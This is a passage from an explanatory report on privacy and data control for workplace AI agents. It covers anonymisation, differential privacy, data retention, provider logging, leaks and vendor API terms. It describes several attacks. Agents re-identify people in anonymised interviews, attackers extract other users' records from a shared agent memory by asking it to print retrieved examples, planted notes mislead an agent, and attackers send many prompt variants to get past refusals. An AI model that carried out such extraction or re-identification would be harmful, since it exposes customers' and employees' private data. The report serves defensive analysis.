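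A proxy can protect people better if it rewrites revealing passages as well as names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) used 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which an agent had already identified the speaker. After Presidio anonymised the transcripts, agents could still identify 26–40 of the speakers, depending on the attacking model. The paper's own method uses a web-searching model to find the details that identify a person, rewrites only those passages, and then tests the result. It left 0–7 speakers identifiable. The rewritten text kept 72–76% of the information a researcher would want, compared with 96% after Presidio.

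Single requests to a language model worked less well. A short instruction to anonymise the text left 11–18 speakers identifiable, and a detailed instruction that also listed what to preserve left 23–33, probably because much of what makes an interview useful also identifies the speaker. Li and colleagues' method takes several rounds of model calls for each document, which is reasonable before publishing a dataset but slow for a support lead waiting for an answer. It would also have to run on the retailer's own machines to avoid sending the original text to a model provider. Two of the open models they tested could do the rewriting locally and performed about as well as GPT-4.1.

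### Working out one salary from two averages

A company can avoid these problems by giving the agent only totals and averages, with no text about individuals. But as with the refund totals for 20 and then 19 customers, subtracting one permitted answer from another can still isolate one person. Suppose the retailer's finance team has ten members with an average salary of 82,000 euros. One of them leaves, and the average for the remaining nine is 80,000:

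10 × 82,000 = 820,000

9 × 80,000 = 720,000

820,000 − 720,000 = 100,000

If nobody else's pay changed, the person who left earned 100,000 euros. Neither answer contains anything for a proxy to replace. Different employees could ask the two questions, months apart. Lahjouji and Colaco count such leaks among the least protected risks in their survey. An agent that remembers earlier answers could also make the comparison by accident while explaining why the finance team's average pay fell.

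### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from any number of answers. The database adds a small random error to each answer, large enough to hide whether a particular person's record is in the data. Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. Let b₁ and b₂ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and let Q be a query with random error. Q is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

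Pr[Q(b₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[Q(b₂) ∈ S] + δ

In words, no answer can be much more likely with a person's record than without it. The number ε (epsilon) limits the difference. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 1.1, at ε = 1 by about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. The number δ (delta) allows for a very small chance that the limit fails, and many systems set it to zero.

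The size of the error depends on how much one person can change the true answer. If the retailer counts customers who returned a kettle, each person changes the count by at most one, and a common method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. Suppose 80 customers returned a kettle in September and 240 in October. At ε = 0.1, each reported count would typically be off by about ten, so the support lead would still see that returns had roughly tripled.

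Salaries are harder because one person can change the total by a large amount. The retailer has to set a ceiling, say 150,000 euros, and count anyone above it as earning exactly that. Desfontaines, in *A glossary of differential privacy terms*, calls this clamping. At ε = 1, the noise would change the total by 150,000 euros on average. That hides the pay of the person who left, but it also shifts the average for a ten-person team by about 15,000 euros, which makes it nearly useless. Across all 200 employees, the same noise shifts the average by only 750 euros. Differential privacy therefore works well for large groups but badly for the small teams that managers often ask about.

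Each answer reveals a little, and the privacy losses add up. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) likens the total loss a company is willing to allow to money it must divide among the parts of a system. OpenDP's *Lecture 7 Composition* shows how software can enforce such a privacy budget. The software subtracts each query's ε from the remaining budget and rejects any query whose ε exceeds what is left. If the retailer sets a budget of 1, the two kettle counts use 0.1 each and leave 0.8. Eight more queries with the same ε use up the rest, and the database then stops answering.

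To allow k queries, the retailer can give each one ε/k. With 100 queries, each gets 0.01 and the typical error in a count rises to 100. The increase from 80 to 240 would then be hard to tell from chance. This is a serious limit for an agent, which may run 20 queries to answer one question from the support lead. Colleagues can pool their answers, so they must share one budget. The retailer could renew it every month, but each renewal would weaken a regular customer's protection. Lahjouji and Colaco describe an alternative in which the user states how accurate an answer must be, and the system uses as little of the budget as it can to reach that accuracy.

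Gaboardi lists resilience to post-processing, which suits agents particularly well because nothing anyone does with a noisy answer afterwards can weaken the guarantee. An agent can search the web, combine the answer with public records or pass it to a more capable model, and the limit on what the answer reveals about any one person still holds, a guarantee that no name detector offers.

Differential privacy doesn't help the agent read the return notes, though. Li and colleagues tested a differentially private method that replaces words in a text at random. At ε = 10 for each word, agents identified nobody, but none of the useful information survived. At ε = 140, which provides almost no formal guarantee, 59% of the useful information survived and agents identified 4–10 of the 53 speakers.

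Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy for statistics. NIST warns that a lack of standards makes it hard to judge vendors' promises, such as a claim that their software makes it impossible to identify anyone. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to assess such claims. The retailer should at least ask a vendor what the value of ε is, what period it covers and whether all users share one budget.

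### What a proxy is good for

Most of the re-identification experiments assume an attacker who wants to find someone, but much of the harm to customers starts with an accident, such as an agent writing a customer's address into a log or pasting it into the wrong channel. Anthropic presents its design as a way to prevent such accidents, and a proxy with ordinary recall would prevent most of them. How long a provider keeps a conversation also matters less if the names in it have been replaced.

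A proxy also limits the damage from a breach. A thief who steals a log with 3,000 real names and addresses can use it immediately. If the log contains only tokens, the thief has to identify the customers one at a time. At the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid, trying all 3,000 would cost $3,000 to $12,000, and most attempts would fail because a return note contains much less information than years of forum posts. The retailer has to store the lookup table elsewhere, under separate access rules, because a thief who gets both can match the tokens to the real names and addresses.

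The best published result for a proxy comes from *SurrogateShield* (2026), which replaces identifiers with realistic false values and restores the originals in the reply. In its own test of 1,124 queries, no real identifier reached the model and no false value remained in a reply. Even if the retailer's messages were just like the test queries, up to about one query in 400 could still leak an identifier. Real messages are probably harder to anonymise, because the tool's developers chose which types of detail the test covered.

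Masking can also reduce what an attacker gains from planted text, because an agent can't leak a value it never received. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* recommends masking for this reason. But masking is off in Agentforce, so a customer who follows this advice may protect only the simpler features.

A proxy that removed all personal data would still leave a company's other secrets exposed. OpenAI's filter looks for eight kinds of detail, all personal identifiers or credentials, and its "secret" category covers passwords and access keys. In an example OpenAI published with the filter, it removes the names, contact details, file number and launch date from a business email, but a reader can still see that the company is planning a product launch and has revised its timeline. In the buyer's message about dropping the kettle's manufacturer in January, the filter might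 remove the buyer's name and perhaps the month. The model would still receive the plan, as well as the supplier's confidential price and the board's sales forecast. The retailer can protect these only by denying the agent access to them or by controlling where the agent can send them.

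## What copies does the agent leave behind, and who can delete them?

Masking rarely removes everything, and several companies may store what remains. When the retailer's agent answers the kettle question, it leaves copies of parts of the refund notes and chat messages in up to eight new places. The table below gives the retention periods that Anthropic documents for Claude Tag for the transcript and the memory. For the hosted index, the monitoring log and the cache, it gives OpenAI's terms for its API, the interface companies use to build their own agents.

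| Copy | Who holds it | How long by default | What deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index and embeddings | The retailer, or OpenAI if it hosts the index | Until somebody deletes it | The retailer (OpenAI clears its servers 30 days later) |
| Session transcript | Anthropic | No limit | Deleting the channel's or workspace's data, or a retention period |
| Abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Expiry |
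| Prompt cache | OpenAI | Up to 24 hours | Expiry |
| Agent's memory | Anthropic | No limit | An administrator, or a request in the channel to forget something |
| Database query log | The retailer | Whatever the retailer chooses | The retailer |
| The reply, and any document the agent writes | Slack, or wherever the agent saved it | The company's settings there | Deletion there |
| Details sent to the courier | The courier | The courier's own terms | The courier |

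The prompt cache holds the model's intermediate calculations on text it has already processed, so the model doesn't have to repeat them when the harness sends the same text again. OpenAI encrypts these calculations and keeps them on the machine that ran the model.

Suppose Aoife Brennan, the customer who burned her hand, asks the retailer to erase her details, as EU law often entitles her to do. Deleting her row from the database would not remove any of these copies. To have them deleted, an employee would have to know that the agent had read her note, and then contact each holder separately.

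### Transcripts in Claude Tag and Slack AI

Claude Tag's transcript is the fullest copy. If somebody edits or deletes a Slack message after the agent has read it, the transcript still contains the original. This includes messages from outside guests, which Anthropic holds as the retailer's data.

To delete everything, the retailer has to disconnect the workspace or uninstall the app. Switching Claude Tag off or letting the subscription lapse deletes nothing by itself. If an employee deletes the first message of a thread or tells Claude to restart, Claude closes the session, but Anthropic archives the full transcript.

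On the Enterprise plan, the retailer can also have Anthropic delete sessions after a set period without activity, from 30 to 36,500 days (about a century). A reaction that reaches Claude counts as activity, so a thumbs-up in the kettle thread would restart the period. Deletion can then take up to 30 more days, so even with the shortest setting a transcript may remain for two months, and backups may last longer. The setting doesn't affect the agent's memory. An administrator could easily miss that the company's retention period for ordinary Claude chats is separate and doesn't apply to Claude Tag's transcripts or memory.

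There is no control for deleting the transcript of a single thread. To remove the kettle conversation, the retailer can delete all of the channel's data or ask Anthropic for help. This is an awkward gap because erasure requests usually concern one person or one conversation.

In the original design of Slack's AI features, the software shows a summary or search answer once and, where possible, never writes it to disk. When Slack has to store a summary, it records which messages the summary came from. If a data loss prevention rule later removes one of those messages, Slack invalidates the summary too.

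Slack calls this design stateless because the model keeps nothing between requests. The models behind Claude Tag also keep nothing between requests, but the software around them saves a transcript, while Slack's software mostly discards the output. Even if a vendor's model retains nothing, other parts of the product may store data.

Under Slack's approach, a colleague who missed the answer has to ask again, and after a mistake nobody can look up what the assistant read. An agent that works on a task for several days also needs some record of what it has done. For a single question about October's refunds, though, the retailer would lose little if the software discarded the working material once the answer was in the thread.

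### Summaries, embeddings and memory

Suppose the manager realises that the message about the colleague's sick leave was too public and deletes it. By then the agent may have saved a note such as "deliveries unchecked in mid-October, Maeve off sick", and another employee may have pasted the agent's summary into a monthly report. Deleting the message would not remove the information about Maeve's sick leave from either text, and a search for the message's original wording would not find them.

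An embedding is easier to delete because it belongs to one passage, and the index can remove both together. But a copied index can lag behind its source, and the agent can still find a deleted message until the copy catches up.

Summaries and notes need a record of their sources, like the one Slack keeps, so that the software can find everything derived from a deleted message. Deleting all of it would often be excessive. A monthly report might draw on 500 messages, for example, and the software could rewrite it without the deleted one. Deleting data from an agent's memory is harder, because the agent decides what to note and may combine facts from several sessions. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that meets the duty to delete data already written to that memory.

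Memory can also carry one person's data into another person's session. The agent saves a note while working for one employee, and the harness puts that note into the context when somebody else asks a related question. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can make it much worse. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, published in 2025, Bo Wang and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records. It stored earlier users' questions and its own solutions, and for each new question it retrieved the four most similar records as examples. The researchers posed as an ordinary user and asked it to print those examples. With 30 such prompts, they extracted 50 of the 200 stored records. They also extracted 26 of 200 records from a shopping agent that retrieved three at a time.

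The theft was possible because those agents kept one memory for all users. A separate memory for each person would prevent it, but colleagues could then no longer build on each other's work, which is much of the reason for putting an agent in a shared channel. Claude Tag's memory is deliberately shared among the members of a channel. An administrator at the retailer with the Owner role can at least open the memory files and delete them one by one. Somebody would have to do this regularly, because the retention setting never deletes these files.

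### What the business terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar basic terms to business customers. The table compares OpenAI's API documentation from late 2026 with Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, an undated help page.

| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's business services |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API requests | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Saved conversations and files | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days on Anthropic's servers |
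| Content linked to misuse | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the safety scores |
| Zero data retention | With OpenAI's approval | By agreement |

The 30-day figure applies to developers who send requests through the API and store nothing with the provider. Providers usually keep data longer when employees use a finished product. Anthropic keeps data in its Enterprise product indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. If an employee clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years. Where the contract permits, it may also anonymise a customer's data for research or statistics and keep the anonymised version for longer. The retailer should read that clause before signing, given how often agents can identify people in anonymised interviews.

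Since March 2023, OpenAI has not used API data to improve its models unless the customer opts in, and it makes the same promise about organisations' data generally. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its personal plans whether it could train on their conversations, and it keeps the data of those who agree for five years. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the change doesn't apply to its business services. But if an employee pastes customers' refund notes into a personal account, even a paid one, the employee's own privacy setting determines whether Anthropic may train on them.

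Zero data retention means that the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after processing a request. At OpenAI, it doesn't stop features designed to store data from doing so. If the retailer has zero retention but keeps its chat archive in OpenAI's hosted search index, OpenAI holds that archive until the retailer deletes it. The same is true of uploaded files and saved conversations. OpenAI also keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it.

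### Keeping logs to catch misuse

Providers have a serious reason to keep some data. Someone can misuse a model through many requests that each look harmless, and a provider that discards each request can't examine them together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests.

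From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers with zero retention. It said none of its staff could read the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open it through a controlled process, for example when an automated system had flagged something. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. Customers who used the models through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google Cloud had their data stored on those platforms instead.

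OpenAI took a different position in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). It accepted that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but it kept zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system to look for such patterns. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

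Anthropic changed its policy less than two weeks later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. OpenAI's system similarly requires customers to set up storage that they control.

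This removes the provider's copy, but the retailer would then have to protect its own store of everything its agent had read, and a company with 200 employees may do that less well than Anthropic. The retailer might reasonably prefer to let the provider hold the data for 30 days and then delete it. A bank with a large security team is clearly better off keeping the data itself.

OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It may then store the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. It may instead keep and read content that its software flags, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks.

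The retailer faces the same conflict over its own logs. If it deletes them after 30 days and discovers in January that a planted refund note misled the agent in October, it can't tell whose records the agent read. Keeping every query and result for a year would solve this, but would create another large store of customer data. A sensible compromise is to keep the time, requester, table and customer numbers for a year, and delete the retrieved text after a month. The retailer could then still notify the right customers.

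### Companies between the customer and the model

Many businesses reach a model through an intermediary, which can keep its own copies. One intermediary, 302.ai, offers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through a single service. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left a storage area open to anyone on the internet. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the area held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers and timestamps. Some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. More than 26,000 archive files held summaries of conversations and the documents users had attached.

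Some of the logs came from a customer support chatbot run by a well-known maker of sex dolls. Most of its customers had probably never heard of 302.ai, and they had no way to know that an intermediary was storing their chats, let alone to delete them. The retailer's customers would be in the same position. A return note about a kettle is less embarrassing, but it may be stored in the same file as an address and a description of an injury. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, also mentions business documents among the files.

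The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had taken anything. The files went offline after the researchers contacted the company. The model makers weren't breached, and their retention terms made no difference because the copies belonged to 302.ai. A transcript is particularly revealing because people explain things to an assistant. A database row may show that a customer got a refund, while the conversation about it shows what the employee suspected and planned to do.

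A customer normally can't check whether a provider honours zero retention. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos found a way to test this. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and login keys to an empty Amazon account. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos knew which prompt they had read.

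Attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods and tried some of the keys in them within hours. At the other two companies, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The hosts may still have kept their promise not to store those requests, because a model has to receive readable text, and an attacker inside the host's systems can copy it as it arrives. Zero retention does protect requests processed before an attacker gets in, since the host has no stored copy to steal.

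Other cases did involve storage. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, removed three hosts after the report and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution. The Chinese developer MiniMax then said that its security software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of the links. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the saved links and found no sign that other content had reached outsiders. But a link can be sensitive by itself, because chat archives often contain links to shared files that anyone with the address can open.

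A retailer that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI avoids intermediaries, which Dragos calls the smallest exposure available. Some exposure remains because Dragos also saw large American providers come back and open links after a request. The retailer could easily use the same method by putting a few fake keys in its chat archive and treating any use of one as a sign that somebody had read a copy.

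### Court orders and evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic may both keep data for longer than usual when the law requires it. In the best-known example, on 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order came in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, who wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. It covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, the Team plan for small businesses and ordinary API use. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, as well as API customers with zero retention, whose content OpenAI had never stored.

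OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who weren't parties to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

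For more than four months, then, a business on the Team plan could press "delete" and its data would still be kept, because of a dispute that didn't involve the business. A promise to delete data after 30 days does not protect against a court order to keep it. Zero retention does, as long as the order only requires the provider to keep data it already has. A company that now stores its own monitoring data would itself have to respond if a court demanded that data.

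The retailer's transcripts could also become evidence in its own disputes. If Aoife Brennan sues over her burned hand, her lawyers will want to know when the retailer learned that the lids came loose. The transcript would show the day the agent read her note, what it told the 40 members of the channel and what they asked next. It might help the retailer by showing that staff acted quickly, but it might also contain a careless question about how many burns would justify a recall, or a wrong guess by the agent that reads like an admission.

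Employees shouldn't assume that such conversations are confidential in the way a talk with a lawyer is. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own defence. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to others. The ruling has limited reach, because Heppner had used a consumer account on his own initiative. Judge Rakoff suggested that the result might differ if Heppner's lawyers had told him to.

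In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant material. Claude Tag's retention setting can't exempt a channel or a person, so the retailer would have to switch off automatic deletion for everyone, or copy the relevant transcripts before they are deleted, through an interface Anthropic offers on its Enterprise plan. Nobody can recover a deleted session, and Anthropic's audit log doesn't record the sessions that the setting deletes. The retailer should therefore keep its own record of the retention period it chose and when it chose it. Otherwise, it may struggle to convince a court that the October transcript was deleted on schedule and not because of the lawsuit.

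## Who controls the data: the company, the software vendor or the AI provider?

Like most business software contracts, Slack's states that customers own their data. But Slack, which belongs to Salesforce, decides which outside programs may read the retailer's messages, how fast they can read them and whether they may keep a copy. The retailer can own its data without controlling this access because owning data gives it far fewer rights than owning a physical object does.

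### What it means to own data

Most legal systems don't treat the information in a database as property. The retailer can sue to get back a kettle taken from its warehouse, but if somebody copies the refunds table, the retailer still has the table. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a contractor that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid the contractor's fees, much as a garage may keep a car until the owner pays for the repair. The English Court of Appeal ruled for the publisher because this right covers only physical things, and nobody can physically possess an electronic database. The ruling didn't depend on the publisher owning the data.

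EU trade secret law protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The retailer's plan to drop the kettle manufacturer in January could qualify. But the retailer will find it harder to show that it took reasonable steps if it lets an agent repeat the plan in a channel that all 200 employees can read.

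The EU also gives the maker of a database a 15-year right to stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent creating the data doesn't count. The refunds table is a by-product of the retailer's own sales, so it may not qualify. The United States has no equivalent right.

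These laws mostly help the retailer stop other people from using its data. They don't oblige a vendor to provide a convenient way to get the data out. That depends on the contract and on who runs the servers.

### What the contract leaves open

Under Slack's supplemental customer terms, as published on its site for US government customers, customers keep ownership of their data (Slack, 2026). Output from Slack's generative AI features also counts as customer data, so the retailer owns a summary of the kettle thread and is responsible for any mistakes in it.

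Under the same terms, customers instruct Salesforce to use their data to train models for features they have access to, and to develop products they will get at no extra cost. Customers who object have to opt out. Salesforce keeps ownership of "aggregated machine learning results". Slack separately promises not to train generative models on customer data unless the customer opts in, so the default permission mainly affects models that rank search results or suggest channels. Slack users complained about this kind of training in 2024, according to The Letter Two's *Slack Opens Up Conversational Data to Power Smarter AI Agents* (2025).

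The supplemental terms don't define "aggregated machine learning results". A search-ranking model trained on thousands of companies' workspaces clearly belongs to Salesforce. An embedding of one of the retailer's messages should belong to the retailer, because it represents only that customer's text. If Slack trained a small model on the retailer's workspace alone, to suggest channels to new employees, it's unclear whether the retailer could take that model when it leaves Slack or have it deleted.

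Usage data is another gray area in software contracts generally. Vendors often reserve the right to use records of how customers use a product, reasoning that these describe the product and not the customer's business. But if 12 of the retailer's employees search for "redundancy pay" in one week, a vendor that reads the search log can learn a good deal about the retailer.

Agents add a newer kind of derived data, the notes they write for themselves. Salesforce announced Agent Memory on 3 December 2026. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as capturing new information from conversations between agents, employees and customers. For example, if a customer tells a sales agent that it plans to expand into Europe, a marketing agent could use that later. Under a clause like Slack's, such a note would probably count as output and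 so as customer data. Even then, owning the notes doesn't guarantee that a company changing vendors can get them in a form the new vendor's agent can use.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms also leave ownership of inputs and outputs with the customer. But both companies have long barred customers from using their services to build competing models, so the customer owns answers that it may not use for every purpose. The retailer would do better to ask vendors for a list than for a statement of ownership. The list should state whether the retailer can export embeddings, memory notes, query logs and usage records or have them deleted, and what else the vendor may do with them.

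### How Slack's terms changed

Slack's API terms (2022) barred developers from using its interfaces to compete with it and allowed Slack to end a developer's access without a reason or notice. The terms had no clause on bulk export or language models. By December 2024, Slack's developer policy (2024) stated that developers had "no independent rights to any Data" and could not use it to train a language model.

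Slack made the larger change on 29 May 2025, when it introduced new API terms. According to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025), they applied immediately to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones. Slack described the change as "reinforcing safeguards". National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports that the terms now prohibited bulk export, long-term copies or indexes, and use of the data in language models, and that the first two had been common practice among Slack's customers.

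Slack also introduced a technical limit. Its *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced that commercial apps outside the Slack Marketplace, its store of reviewed apps, could fetch only 15 messages per request and make one request a minute, or 21,600 messages a day. If the retailer's 200 employees each write 30 messages on 250 working days, they produce 1.5 million a year, which would take about ten weeks to copy at that speed. Marketplace apps kept their higher limits, and customers' own internal apps had no restrictions.

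The change hit Glean particularly hard because its workplace search engine and AI assistant relied on a central index of customers' messages, documents and other records. Cyprus Mail (2025) carried a report from the technology news site The Information that Glean and similar apps could no longer index or store Slack data long-term. A forum reply to kenseii, in *Supporting private channels and direct messages documents from slack*, explains that the search company Elastic also had no plans to extend its Slack connector because of the new terms and rate limits, and would probably offer live search instead.

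In October 2025 Slack revised the terms again. It said the section on apps distributed beyond an organisation had never applied to a customer's own internal apps, and added wording to make this clearer. The revised terms (Slack, 2025) forbid providers of third-party apps from training language models on the data or exporting messages in bulk without a separate agreement. Providers also can't use one customer's data to benefit another. The ban on lasting copies applies to third parties using Slack's two search interfaces, who may store results only briefly.

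Slack offers the newer of these interfaces, real-time search, as a replacement for copying messages. It lets an outside assistant search Slack live and returns only messages that the employee making the request is allowed to read. The AI Economy (2026) reported in February that the interface and Slack's MCP connector had become generally available, and that more than 50 partners had built products with them.

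Glean switched to Slack's real-time search (RTS) on 3 March 2026, and its *Upgrade to Slack RTS* requires every customer that connects Slack to use it. Glean now fetches messages when someone asks a question instead of indexing their text. It still indexes messages for customers with a documented exception from Slack. Glean warned that customers that didn't move would get less up-to-date results and that its Slack assistant might stop working for them.

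Three months later Anthropic, which had already partnered closely with Slack on the MCP connector, launched Claude Tag in Slack. By default, Anthropic indefinitely keeps transcripts of what Claude has read, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside companies shouldn't hold lasting copies of Slack messages. Claude Tag may still comply with the rules, because the ban covers only messages obtained through the search interfaces, and Slack can also make separate agreements with partners. But customers can't tell from the public terms why Anthropic may keep transcripts when Glean may not keep an index.

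### Security or lock-in?

Slack argues that every copy of a company's messages is another place they can leak from. It introduced the rate limit to restrict "the bulk exfiltration of data by unvetted third-party applications". Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, updated in April 2026, adds that searching messages in place removes the need for duplicates and respects each user's permissions. Critics argue that Salesforce is using its position as host to steer customers to its own AI. In a message quoted by Salesforce Ben, Glean told customers that the change was "hampering your ability to use your data with your chosen enterprise AI platform". UC Today's *Salesforce Reportedly Blocks Rivals From Using Slack Data* warned of lock-in, where customers stay with a vendor because leaving is too costly or awkward.

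The security argument has merit, because copies can outlive deleted messages and can be exposed, as 302.ai's stored chats were. Live search can also come close to enforcing the audience rule, which a copied index doesn't do by itself. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, an app that searches from within a public channel gets results only from public channels, even if the person asking can read private ones.

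Security doesn't explain all of the terms, though. The ban on using Slack's interfaces to compete with Slack protects Slack's business, whether or not the data is secure. The customer also can't waive the rule on copies, although a rule meant only to protect customers could let an informed customer do so. Even if the retailer examined Glean's security, accepted the risk and gave written permission for an index, Glean would still need Slack's consent.

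Live search also leaves Slack in control of the results. Slack searches by meaning only for customers whose plan includes its own AI search. For everyone else, the interface matches keywords without synonyms, so a search for "revenue" won't find a message about "profit". An outside assistant can rearrange what Slack returns, but it can't find a message that Slack left out. The retailer may have to buy Slack's AI search to get good answers from an assistant made by one of Slack's competitors. This is a stronger argument for the critics than the ban on copies, because giving some customers worse search doesn't make anyone's data safer.

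Some of the criticism goes too far. UC Today worried about companies that must archive messages for legal reasons, but Slack provides a separate interface for archiving, legal discovery and data loss prevention. Early summaries described a ban on "use" in language models, which could be misread to mean that no model may read Slack messages. But Slack announced real-time search for AI apps on the same day, and the October text bars training.

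The retailer's own agent is in a better position than Glean, since Slack has repeatedly said that internal apps face no restrictions. Kemple even promises customers "full control" of their data. But under its legal terms, Slack can still end anyone's access to its interfaces without a reason or notice, and its liability is capped at $100. Slack's rules on storing data also conflict. Its technical documentation prohibits all developers from storing anything they retrieve through real-time search, while the terms prohibit only third parties from doing so. The terms take precedence when the documents conflict, but they also require developers to follow the documentation. Before building an index from search results, the retailer should get Slack's written answer on whether the ban applies to internal apps.

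The exemption for internal apps helps companies that have enough engineers to build their own tools. A large bank can build its own index of Slack messages, but a retailer with 200 employees would normally buy one from a vendor, which would be subject to the restrictions on third parties.

### Charging outside agents for access

A vendor that controls the interface can also charge for it. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported in October 2026 that Salesforce was leading the software industry's attempt to charge businesses for using outside AI tools in its products. Digital Matters' *Salesforce Agent Registration* (2026) summarises the plan from a help article that Salesforce published on 17 September.

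Many companies now connect an agent to Salesforce through an employee's login. Under Salesforce's plan, an administrator registers each agent and can give it narrower permissions than a person has. Salesforce compares this to "issuing the agent its own badge, rather than lending it an employee badge". Every successful call by a registered agent, through MCP or directly, uses Flex Credits, the units in which Salesforce sells usage. Traditional integrations keep their current pricing.

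The deadlines differ by customer:

- Companies that bought on or after 17 September 2026 must register agents that use Salesforce's interfaces within three months of a notice that the feature is available.
- Existing customers must register such agents and move to the new billing when they renew.
- Anyone who uses a Salesforce MCP connector must register within three months of the notice, whenever they bought.

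Salesforce still hasn't published the price per call, which its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026), dated 31 August, lists as "TBA". In mid-November, Digital Matters had seen no announcement that registration was available, and metering hadn't started. Salesforce has promised 30 days' notice before metering starts. On 3 December it announced Agent Identity, which appears to be the registration feature. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported the same day that Salesforce now distinguishes two types of agent, and that the more autonomous type will use credits when it connects through MCP.

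Suppose the retailer kept its customer records in Salesforce and its agent answered 50 questions a day, making 20 calls for each. Over 250 working days, it would make 250,000 calls. That would cost $2,500 a year at one cent a call, or $25,000 at 10 cents, which is roughly what Salesforce charges for an agent's action, according to 虎嗅网's *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026). The retailer may have to sign its next renewal before it can tell which figure is closer.

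Giving an agent its own identity is good security practice, but tying billing to registration gives companies a reason to leave agents on employees' logins to avoid the fee, which registration should prevent. Charging per call also discourages least-privilege access, since one broad request for all October refunds would cost less than 20 narrow requests for counts.

Other vendors are moving in the same direction, although the evidence is thinner. 虎嗅网 reports that SAP, whose software runs many large companies' accounts and supply chains, changed its policy in April 2026 so that outside agents can no longer plan and carry out work through its interfaces on their own and must go through SAP's assistant, Joule. In June SAP blocked workarounds and began charging per call for its integration gateway. The article also lists usage charges at ServiceNow and Workday. It gives inconsistent years for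 SAP's change, so a customer should check these details against its own contract. If they are right, SAP's policy is more restrictive than Salesforce's, because a customer can't simply pay to use the agent it prefers.

### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives business customers rights that vendors must honor. Its best-known part lets users of connected products, such as cars and farm machinery, obtain the data those products generate, but its rules on switching between cloud services matter more to the retailer. These rules cover software that vendors run for customers over the internet, which would normally include Slack and Claude Tag. They also apply to vendors based outside the EU that serve customers in it.

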